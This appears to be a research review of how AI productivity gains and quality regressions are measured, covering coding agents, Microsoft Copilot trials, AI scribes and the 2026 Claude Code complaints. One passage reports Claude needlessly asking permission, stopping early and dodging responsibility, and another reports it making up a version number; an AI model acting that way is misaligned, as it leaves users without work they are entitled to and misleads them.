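A company can also merge more code by reviewing it less thoroughly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

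He and colleagues attribute only part of the 2.09x increase to AI. They estimate a gain of 1.46x at April 2026 usage levels by comparing each developer before and after adoption, and with colleagues in the same month. The rest of the increase reflects changes that affected the whole company at once, some of which may also have come from AI. The 1.46x estimate is uncertain because two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave smaller gains that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

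Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. The company did not have to undo merged changes more often, which is reassuring about obvious faults. But a merged pull request in 2026 had usually passed a weaker human check than one in 2024, so counts from the two years are not quite comparable as measures of output.

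The study also offers evidence on whether the gains came from better models or simply from using agents. He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three Claude releases, including Opus 4.5, but few developers were still working without AI by then, so the test was weak. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code on early adopters' commits rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out, which is some evidence that better models mattered too.

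### Microsoft's rollout and the novelty effect

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) looked for a novelty effect at Microsoft, which gave engineers access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They followed engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and predicted how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools, based on colleagues who never used either one.

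Adopters merged 24% more than predicted through 29 April, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. The data rule out a quick collapse but not a slow decline. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found no effect, as expected.

The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is what command-line agents added to older AI tools. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one. But people with a lot of code to finish have more reason to use an agent, so this doesn't show that daily use causes a 50% gain. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

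### What logs record and what they leave out

Logs are a good record of who uses which tool and for how long. Because Microsoft had a list of every engineer who could have tried Copilot CLI, Murphy-Hill and colleagues could compare users with engineers who had not tried it, which a survey of users would not have allowed. The odds that an engineer would try it were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it.

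Logs also record habits that people don't notice. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two years of records from 800 users of JetBrains programming software with a survey of 62 other developers. Half of the 800 regularly used the JetBrains AI assistant by 2024, and half never did.

| Measure | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | Survey answers about the effect of AI |
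|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive |
| Deletions | +102 | +8 | 44% edit code more often, 50% no change |
| Returns to the program from another window | +6 | −8 | 26% switch tasks more often, 21% less, 53% no change |

AI users produced more according to both the logs and the survey, although typing is a poor measure of productivity. The results differ more on editing and interruptions, because AI users in the logs deleted much more over time and switched windows slightly more often, while about half of the survey respondents had noticed no change. The respondents may still have been right, since they were not the people whose work was logged, and switching windows is not the same as switching tasks. The AI users had also chosen to use the assistant, so they may have differed from non-users in ways unrelated to AI.

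Logs leave out the tasks that people never give to AI, just as METR's second trial left out the tasks that developers withheld. An agent may succeed at nearly everything in a set of transcripts because its users have learned what not to ask. Logs also can't record what would have happened without AI. Deng, Anthropic and Epoch AI used a model to guess this, and the other researchers compared users with people who had not adopted the tool, or had not adopted it yet.

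These sources are judged here by how well they measured the amount of finished software developers delivered. The transcripts indicated that AI saved a lot of time on the tasks people gave it, but Deng warned that the gain in productivity was much smaller. The JetBrains survey correctly showed the direction of the change but not its size. Counts of lines and commits greatly overstated the increase in finished work. Pull requests were a closer measure, but they still rose about three times as much as releases among GitHub developers who adopted agents (65% against 20%), and about twice as much as the largest increase in completed issues that Chen and Stratton's data allow.

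## Office and clinic assistants: minutes saved as reported and as measured

Unlike programming, most office and medical work has no output that is easy to count, so researchers usually study the time it takes. They have done so for two widely used products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs. AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. For both, we can compare what users say with the software's records.

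### Twenty-six minutes a day

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 departments and agencies. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 of them answered a survey towards the end and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

Respondents chose a range of time saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints. They counted the top range as 60 minutes, which lowers the average if some people saved two hours. But the scale, like BNY Mellon's survey of engineers, had no option for people who lost time.

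Respondents probably used Copilot more than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents said they had never used it, while Microsoft's usage records show that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. Even if every respondent estimated their own saving correctly, the average for all 20,000 staff could be anywhere from about 9 minutes, if non-respondents saved nothing, to 26 minutes.

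### Diaries and observed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, reported a closer study in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random. In November 2024 it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, listing each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without it. It received 300 usable diaries.

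The diary also included questions about whether the person used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task without it. Surveys usually leave these questions out. If the person didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss.

Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of such tasks gives about 4.6 hours a week per diary before this correction and about 2 hours after it, or about 25 minutes a working day. The correction may be too strict about task substitution, because a summary that nobody would have written by hand may still be useful. But volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries, and every figure still depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

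To check those guesses, department staff watched six people do short tasks with Copilot and five colleagues do them without it. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Diary: hours saved per task | Diary: after correction | Observed minutes, with and without Copilot | Accuracy, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research or reports | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12.6 and 41.6 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
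| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 and 7.7 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Making slides | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 and 18.5 | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Analyzing data | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25.0 and 20.6 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

Both the diaries and the observations show that Copilot saves a lot of time on summaries. For data analysis, the diaries recorded a saving, but in the observations the people with Copilot were slower and less accurate. Slides took less time with Copilot but were much worse, so a diary that recorded only minutes would have missed the drop in quality. The observations covered 11 people in total, so moving one skilled Excel user to the other group could reverse the result for a task. The Department for Business and Trade treats the observations only as a supplement to the diaries.

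It found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. However, it had collected little data on the question.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) surveyed both 1,716 staff who had Copilot and 2,535 who did not. After adjusting for their jobs and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. It also reports savings of 26 minutes for finding information and 25 for writing emails, so the 19 minutes seems to be an average per task, not a total for the day. That makes it hard to compare with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial. Licences also went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, there were no measurements from before the trial, and all the times were self-reported.

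### What Microsoft's logs recorded

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that Microsoft ran on Copilot between September 2023 and October 2024. The experiment randomly assigned Copilot to half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Microsoft asked the firms to keep to that assignment for six months, but some workers in the comparison group obtained licences anyway. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, measured time from Outlook, Teams and Word logs instead of asking workers to estimate it.

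Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours less, or about 15 minutes a working day, and replied to as many email threads as before. Time in meetings and in Word did not change significantly, although people used Copilot most in Teams. Regular users finished documents they worked on with others about 25% sooner, but workers did not complete more documents overall.

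The 15 minutes is an average over everyone who received a licence, including the 10% who never used it. Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Receiving a licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users. If they account for the whole average saving of 1.3 hours a week, they saved an average of about 3.6 hours a week (1.3 / 0.36), or 43 minutes a day. If occasional users also saved some time, the figure for regular users is lower.

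How the logs define time matters at least as much. An Outlook session begins when someone opens an email and can run for up to 15 minutes after they open the last one. If a worker opens emails at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20 and leaves each on the screen while doing something else, the log shows a 35-minute session. If the worker reads the same three emails one after another at 9:00, the session lasts about 17 minutes, although the reading took just as long. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may have come from this. The grouping was also useful in itself, because it gave regular users almost four more hours a week in uninterrupted blocks of at least half an hour.

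An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), counted only time spent reading email. On that measure, workers with Copilot saved 12 minutes a week on average, and regular users saved half an hour.

| Source | Whose time | Measure | Minutes saved per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Survey respondents | Own estimate, all tasks | 26 |
| Department for Business and Trade | Diary keepers | Own estimate, corrected | about 25 |
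| Dillon and colleagues | Everyone given Copilot | Outlook sessions | 15 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Regular users | Outlook sessions | 43 |
| *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* | Everyone given Copilot | Reading email | 2 |
| *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* | Regular users | Reading email | 6 |

The civil servants' estimate is consistent with the logs. More than 80% of the survey respondents said they used Copilot at least several times a week, so regular users are the fairer comparison, and the estimate of 26 minutes lies between 6 and 43. The logs also miss some savings. Summarizing meetings was the most common task in the diaries, and someone who no longer has to write up a meeting saves time even if the meeting is no shorter. But multiplying 26 minutes by the number of people on the payroll would be a mistake, because the average for everyone given a licence was at most 15 minutes in the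 logs, and those workers were at firms interested enough in Copilot to join the experiment.

### Seconds per note, and how tired doctors feel

Doctors write a note after each appointment, and the record system logs how long the note is open, so researchers can measure directly whether AI scribes save time. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to work as usual.

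The trial lasted two months. 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital technology managers, reports that doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But time per note also fell by 18 seconds in the comparison group, so Nabla itself probably saved about 23 seconds per note. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes.

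This is a reason not to rely on a before-and-after comparison, even one that uses logs. A doctor who checked their own records would have found a 41-second improvement and credited all of it to the scribe, although over 40% of it would have happened without one.

HealthDay (2025) reports that the trial's main outcome was time per note, and that questionnaires on burnout, pace of work and stress from the record system were secondary outcomes. The trial's results suggest that scribes may improve doctors' well-being, but it was short and took place at one academic medical center, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

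A second randomized trial, by Afshar, Baumann and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin, appeared in the same issue of NEJM AI and focused mainly on well-being. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, AI scribes reduced burnout and time spent on notes. Consultant360, a site for clinicians, reports that exhaustion and detachment from other people fell, but doctors' sense of professional fulfillment did not rise significantly.

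A doctor who says that a scribe has changed their working life may be right that work feels better but overestimate the time saved. TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors' Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time* suggests one reason work feels better: doctors no longer have to listen, think and document all at once. Their appointments last as long as before, so they may go home no earlier.

A civil servant with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade that meetings had been exhausting because they had to catch every word, and that with Copilot they could relax enough to take a sip of water. Copilot did not shorten meetings in Microsoft's experiment, and it presumably did not shorten this person's, but the benefit was real. People with conditions such as ADHD and dyslexia were also more likely than other users to recommend Copilot.

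Self-reports are more trustworthy about strain than about time. Asking people is the normal way to find out how exhausted they feel, while a clock can measure time better than they can. Random assignment removes the worry that only enthusiasts got the tool, but the answers are still not neutral, because the doctors knew whether they had a scribe. Some may have answered generously in the hope of keeping it, and some in the comparison group may have been disappointed not to get one.

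Evidence from 2026 also indicates small time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study at several hospital systems, in which clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their appointments saved the most time. The scribes were not randomly assigned, so these clinicians may have differed in other ways, such as in how much paperwork they started with. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) reports similar gains among primary care doctors, along with a separate study in which notes written by people were better than the scribes' notes. A saving of 23 seconds would be lost if a poorer note takes up an extra minute of the next doctor's time.

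### Whether the gains last

If these results came from excitement about a new tool, they should shrink within months. Microsoft's experiment is the best test because it followed the same people for half a year. In the first weeks, 55% of workers with a licence used Copilot at least once a week. The share then fell and held steady at about 37% in the last two months. Some of the early use came from curiosity and training sessions.

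Although some people stopped using Copilot, the time saved on email appeared in the first month and persisted throughout the study. Either the people who stopped had been saving little, or those who continued got better at using it, and we can't tell which from the average. There was a novelty effect on use but no sign of one on measured time.

Whether use of a tool looks steady depends on how often someone must use it to count as a user. The Government Digital Service found that adoption of Copilot reached 83% in October 2024 and stayed at around 80%, but this counted anyone who had used it once in 30 days. At the Department for Business and Trade, which was part of the same trial, about 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week and 30% on a typical working day. Daily use peaked at 50% on 8 October, soon after the trial began. Someone who went from daily to monthly use would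 still have counted towards the 80%. By the end of the trial, use in Outlook had fallen 10% from its peak and use in Word 5%.

Satisfaction seems to have lasted beyond the first weeks. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its Copilot users in February 2025, the fifth month of its trial, and 77% of respondents were extremely interested in keeping their licence. Half said they had been extremely interested in getting one when they first heard about Copilot, though they were answering from memory. Users who had lost interest may also have ignored the survey, which 52% of licence holders did not complete.

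The evidence that gains grow with practice is weak. Civil servants who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, while the department's training sessions made little difference. Experimenting on your own work may be the best way to learn, or people who already like a tool may spend more time on it. The same two explanations could account for the greater savings among doctors who use scribes most. In Microsoft's experiment, which avoided this self-selection problem, the saving on email appeared immediately.

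### Saved time, pay and hours in Denmark

If millions of people really save time, their pay or hours might eventually change. Denmark is a good place to look because its statistical office can link survey answers to official records of every employee's pay and hours. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers.

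*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported average time savings of 3%. In a 37-hour week that is a little over an hour, or 13 minutes a day, close to the 15 minutes in Microsoft's logs.

The researchers then compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 for chatbot users and for similar non-users. The differences in both pay and hours were close to zero. The 2025 version ruled out effects larger than 1%. The March 2026 update, which uses records up to December 2024, rules out only effects larger than 2%. Pay and hours did not change noticeably even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains.

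Workers may still have been right about the time they saved, despite this result. Some 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which would leave their recorded hours unchanged. A small gain is also hard to detect in pay. If a third of a 3% time saving reached workers' pay, they would earn 1% more, which the updated estimate cannot distinguish from zero. The 2025 version concluded that employers passed on little of the gain.

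Larger claims of time saved are harder to reconcile with the records. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, at least an eighth of their working time. Most Danish workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year, so most who had become that much more productive had at least one chance to ask for a raise. Workplaces that promoted chatbots also did not hire or shed more workers than others, or pay more in total wages. The extra work may have been worth little, or the savings may have been smaller than workers thought, and pay records alone are not enough to tell which.

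Some of the time saved may have gone into new tasks. In the surveys, about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. These tasks included drafting more content, checking what the AI had written and drawing up rules for its use.

The one career difference Humlum and Vestergaard found is that users have been more likely to change occupation since chatbots arrived, often moving into IT support or office administration. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few people switched to raise the average. AI may not have caused the moves, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

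All the office data and the UCLA trial date from early 2025 or before. They cover assistants that summarized and drafted on request, not the agents of 2026.

The best available measure of time saved is the logs from randomized experiments. Civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day, while the logs showed a saving of 15 minutes across everyone given Copilot. Unlike the developers in METR's first trial, the civil servants were right that the tool saved time, but their figure was probably too high for staff as a whole. The 3% saving reported by Danish workers was closer to the logged figure, though they used a wider range of chatbots and the match may be luck. For doctors, the logs showed that scribes saved only seconds per note, too little to free up their evenings. But the trials' questionnaires on exhaustion support the doctors who say that scribes make the work easier, a benefit that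 logs of note-writing time would mostly miss.

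## Complaints that Claude and GPT-4 had become worse

Judging whether a familiar tool has become worse should be easier than estimating time saved, because users only have to remember how the tool worked last month, not imagine doing the work without AI. Complaints that a tool has become worse are still anecdotes, and posts can follow a change without showing its true size. They could be useful as an alarm if they start when something goes wrong and not at other times.

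### Seven weeks in 2026

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent. Reasoning effort controls how much text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts or answers. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company began investigating the reports that month, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

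In early April, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session logs. She wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that two deliberate changes had affected how much Claude reasoned, and that Anthropic had evaluated both carefully. One was "adaptive thinking", introduced in February, in which the model decides how long to reason. The other was the lower default effort, which he called "a sweet spot" for most users. Anyone who wanted more could change the setting.

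Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, but the complaints went on. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set the effort to maximum and still found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive. Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened the model to use less, which the company denied. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, Anthropic pointed to a post from 6 March that explained how to change the setting.

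On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem that named three faults, all in the harness. The company said the models had not changed and that developers who used them directly through its programming interface (API) were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reports that by then several heavy users had said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier answers.

| Fault | Dates in 2026 | Models |
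|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on wordiness | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### How each fault worked

Models generally do better when they reason for longer, but they take more time and use more of a subscriber's allowance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic made medium effort the default after its tests showed that it was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It announced the change in a dialog box and later added more notices, but most users stayed on medium. One commenter on Hacker News noticed the change only when output quality "nosedived", and lost about a day's work.

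Anthropic said in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it deliberately chose a default that its own tests had shown to be slightly worse, and Cherny had listed lower token use (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes) among the benefits of that default. Users who suspected a deliberate cut in reasoning were right about this change, but that does not prove that the motive was a shortage of computing power.

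The second fault was a programming mistake. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can see why it made each change. To avoid processing the whole conversation again for every message, Anthropic keeps a processed copy in a cache, which expires when the user has been away for a while. To reduce the amount of text that then has to be processed again, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block.

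Suppose Claude decides to leave a strange line of code alone because an older program depends on it. A few turns later it can still see the line, but not its reason for keeping it, so it may "fix" the line. Users described this as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The constant deletions of earlier reasoning also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

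The third fault was two sentences in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time to test their effects, and found that this instruction had lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

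### Why Anthropic's own checks missed them

Anthropic's tests did detect the loss from lower effort. The mistake was in assuming that users would accept it in exchange for speed.

Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the deletion bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a test that runs a task from start to finish never pauses for that long. Many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Even when they tried the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave the faulty code changes to its AI code reviewer, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

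A fault that affects only some sessions can also barely change the average. Suppose a bug cuts the success rate from 60% to 30% in sessions that have been idle, and one session in ten has been idle. The overall success rate falls by only three points. But Willison (2026), who had 11 idle sessions open when he read the postmortem, estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. The same bug would lower his success rate by more than 15 points.

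The limit on wordiness passed several weeks of internal testing because Anthropic's initial evaluations showed no loss. A three-point drop like this one can easily be due to chance on a 500-task test. For a model that solves half of its tasks, the two versions would need separate sets of about 2,200 tasks each before the drop reached two standard errors, or fewer if both attempted the same tasks.

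Anthropic has since said it will have more staff use the public build, run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and release riskier changes gradually.

### What the 6,852 sessions showed

Laurenzo's analysis is the most detailed evidence that any user produced. It covered 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) between January and March 2026, all from work on a compiler, the kind of software that translates code into instructions for a chip. Ben Vanik did the data analysis. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineering post about the dispute, summarizes the findings:

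- Claude read 6.6 files for each edit before the decline, which began in mid-February, and 2.0 after it. A third of its later edits were to files it had not read.
- A script that caught Claude dodging responsibility, asking for needless permission or stopping early was never triggered before 8 March, and 173 times in the 17 days after that.
- The estimated cost of the same amount of human effort rose from $345 a month to $42,121, because Claude's work needed so much correction.

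These counts come from usage logs, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. They show that Claude behaved differently for this team, and roughly when the change began. They are weaker evidence of how much worse its work became. The script's count of zero means little unless the script was already running before 8 March. Costs also rise when a team runs more agents at once. Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 in early February, so some of the change in how Claude behaved may reflect the new model.

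The analysis went too far in explaining the decline. It claimed that Claude's reasoning had shrunk by about 67% by late February, and that Anthropic had then hidden this by removing the reasoning from users' logs. Cherny replied that the removal affected only what users saw, so anyone who measured reasoning from logs saved after the change would mistake the missing text for a drop in reasoning. The removal began in March and so doesn't explain a drop in February, but Cherny accepted that adaptive thinking could have contributed to that drop.

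Later the same day, Cherny looked at five sessions from another user who already had effort set to high. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, and the turns with a lot of reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns. The postmortem does not list this among the three faults. *Thinking Depth Regression* had relied on Cherny's explanation, and its author conceded after the postmortem that the measurements had held up better than the theories about what caused them.

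InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the symptoms in the analysis as a close match for the three faults, but the dates don't fit well. The decline began in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first fault. The 173 incidents were over by about 25 March, the day before the deletion bug arrived, and the limit on wordiness came after Laurenzo had published the analysis. Of the three faults, that leaves only the lower default effort as a possible cause. But Laurenzo, posting in the same Hacker News thread as bcherny, said the decline happened with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If those settings applied throughout, none of the three faults explains most of what the logs recorded. Anthropic may have missed a cause, or the new model or the team's own work may account for the decline.

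### The bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar incident half a year earlier, in August 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic first described two bugs on 9 September in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. It published the full postmortem on 17 September.

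InfoQ (2025) lists three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers from 5 August, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second put odd characters or broken code into some answers from 25 August. The software normally chooses a model's next word from only the most likely candidates, but the third bug, a compiler error, disrupted that step for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

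The symptoms differed between models and hardware, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that scores only the final result will pass a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it, but the user sees the mistake and has to wait for the correction. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

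In two episodes, users correctly reported problems that Anthropic's evaluations largely missed. Both times, the company said it had not reduced quality to cope with demand, and none of the bugs it described suggests that it had.

### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

The best-known earlier complaints were about OpenAI's GPT-4. In the weeks before July 2023, many users said its answers had got worse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI* (2023), OpenAI's Peter Welinder replied on 13 July that the company had not made it "dumber" and that each new version was smarter than the last. He suggested that people notice more problems as they use a system more heavily. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off.

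If people are just getting used to a tool, their opinion of it should decline gradually, and at different times depending on when each of them started using it. A fault should affect many people from the same date until the provider fixes it. Nobody collected the complaints of 2023 in a form that would show which pattern they followed.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The table shows results from the paper's revised version.

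| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Puts a yes or no in square brackets, exactly as asked | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Writes code that passes its tests as given | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers questions that need several searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

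Some of these changes are much smaller than they look. The June model did put its answers in square brackets, but it capitalized the first letter when the instruction had not. It also put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers ran it directly. Without the marks, the June code scored 18 points higher than the March code, although with only 50 problems that gain is about 1.9 standard errors and could be luck. The March model also had formatting problems. It did badly on the search questions partly because it did not write its answers in the form that the surrounding software expected.

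In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton criticized the first version of the study. That version had tested only prime numbers, so the right answer was always "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". The March model had listed the possible divisors without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behavior had changed but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

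Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the March model still did much better. The two results are compatible because the tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with a factor below 30, so no shortcut would help. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about two-thirds of the composite numbers in their range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the whole test, which is what the March model scored.

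This doesn't prove that the March model was using the shortcut, and Chen and colleagues found the reasoning mostly sound in the eight answers they read. But its score of 84% doesn't show that it could test for primes either. The June model called almost every number composite, so it got nearly all the primes wrong, partly because it had stopped following the instruction to work step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June.

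Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later restated their view that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. A user whose prompts had stopped working could reasonably say that GPT-4 had become worse, even if it could still do the task. Their critique therefore addresses the claim that GPT-4 had lost abilities, but not the complaint that it had become less useful. Claude Code users could reasonably make the same complaint in 2026, when Anthropic said that the models were unchanged but users were getting worse work.

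The study doesn't establish whether that complaint was right. Its tasks were not a sample of what users did. It also compared dated versions offered to developers, while many of the people complaining used ChatGPT, which OpenAI adjusted regularly. James Zou, a co-author, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

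### Complaints that led to nothing

In August 2024, users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues, and that it had changed neither the model nor the software that runs it (reproduced in Willison, 2024). This is the clearest known case of a false alarm, but the evidence for it is Anthropic's own account. The statement that nothing had changed is stronger evidence than the investigation, because a year later the company's evaluations failed to detect real bugs.

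Benchmark results that seem to prove a decline can also be misleading. In April 2026, the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or secretly weakened, because its accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had barely changed. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, dates the dispute to 13 April at the latest, after Anthropic had fixed the first two faults in Claude Code and before it introduced the third.

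OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025 was more thorough. Complaints had increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September, although OpenAI saw no problem in its own use or in its main statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team tested one hypothesis after another for a week, while all OpenAI staff used the same setup as customers. The team found no large fault but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In a growing share of sessions, Codex was also summarizing the conversation to make room for more, and its performance fell with each summary. Some users complained that Codex had become slower, but response times had improved on average.

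Some of those complaints may have had a real cause. On 8 January 2026, a user found another fault, which OpenAI had released on 1 October and which a dedicated team had not found in a week of investigation. A security step was deleting settings that tell programs where to find certain software libraries, so some mathematical work fell back on much slower methods. In a test in johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, one calculation took 11 times as long as it should have. OpenAI fixed the fault on 9 January. It can't explain all the complaints, because it affected only some technical setups and appeared two weeks after the complaints increased.

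### Complaints as an alarm

| Complaints | What investigation found | Days from first fault to explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mid-2023 | Changed behavior, unclear whether worse overall | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, August 2024 | Nothing | n/a |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | 43 |
| Codex, September to October 2025 | Several small faults, and one more in January | 99 for the last fault |
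| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Three harness faults | 50 |

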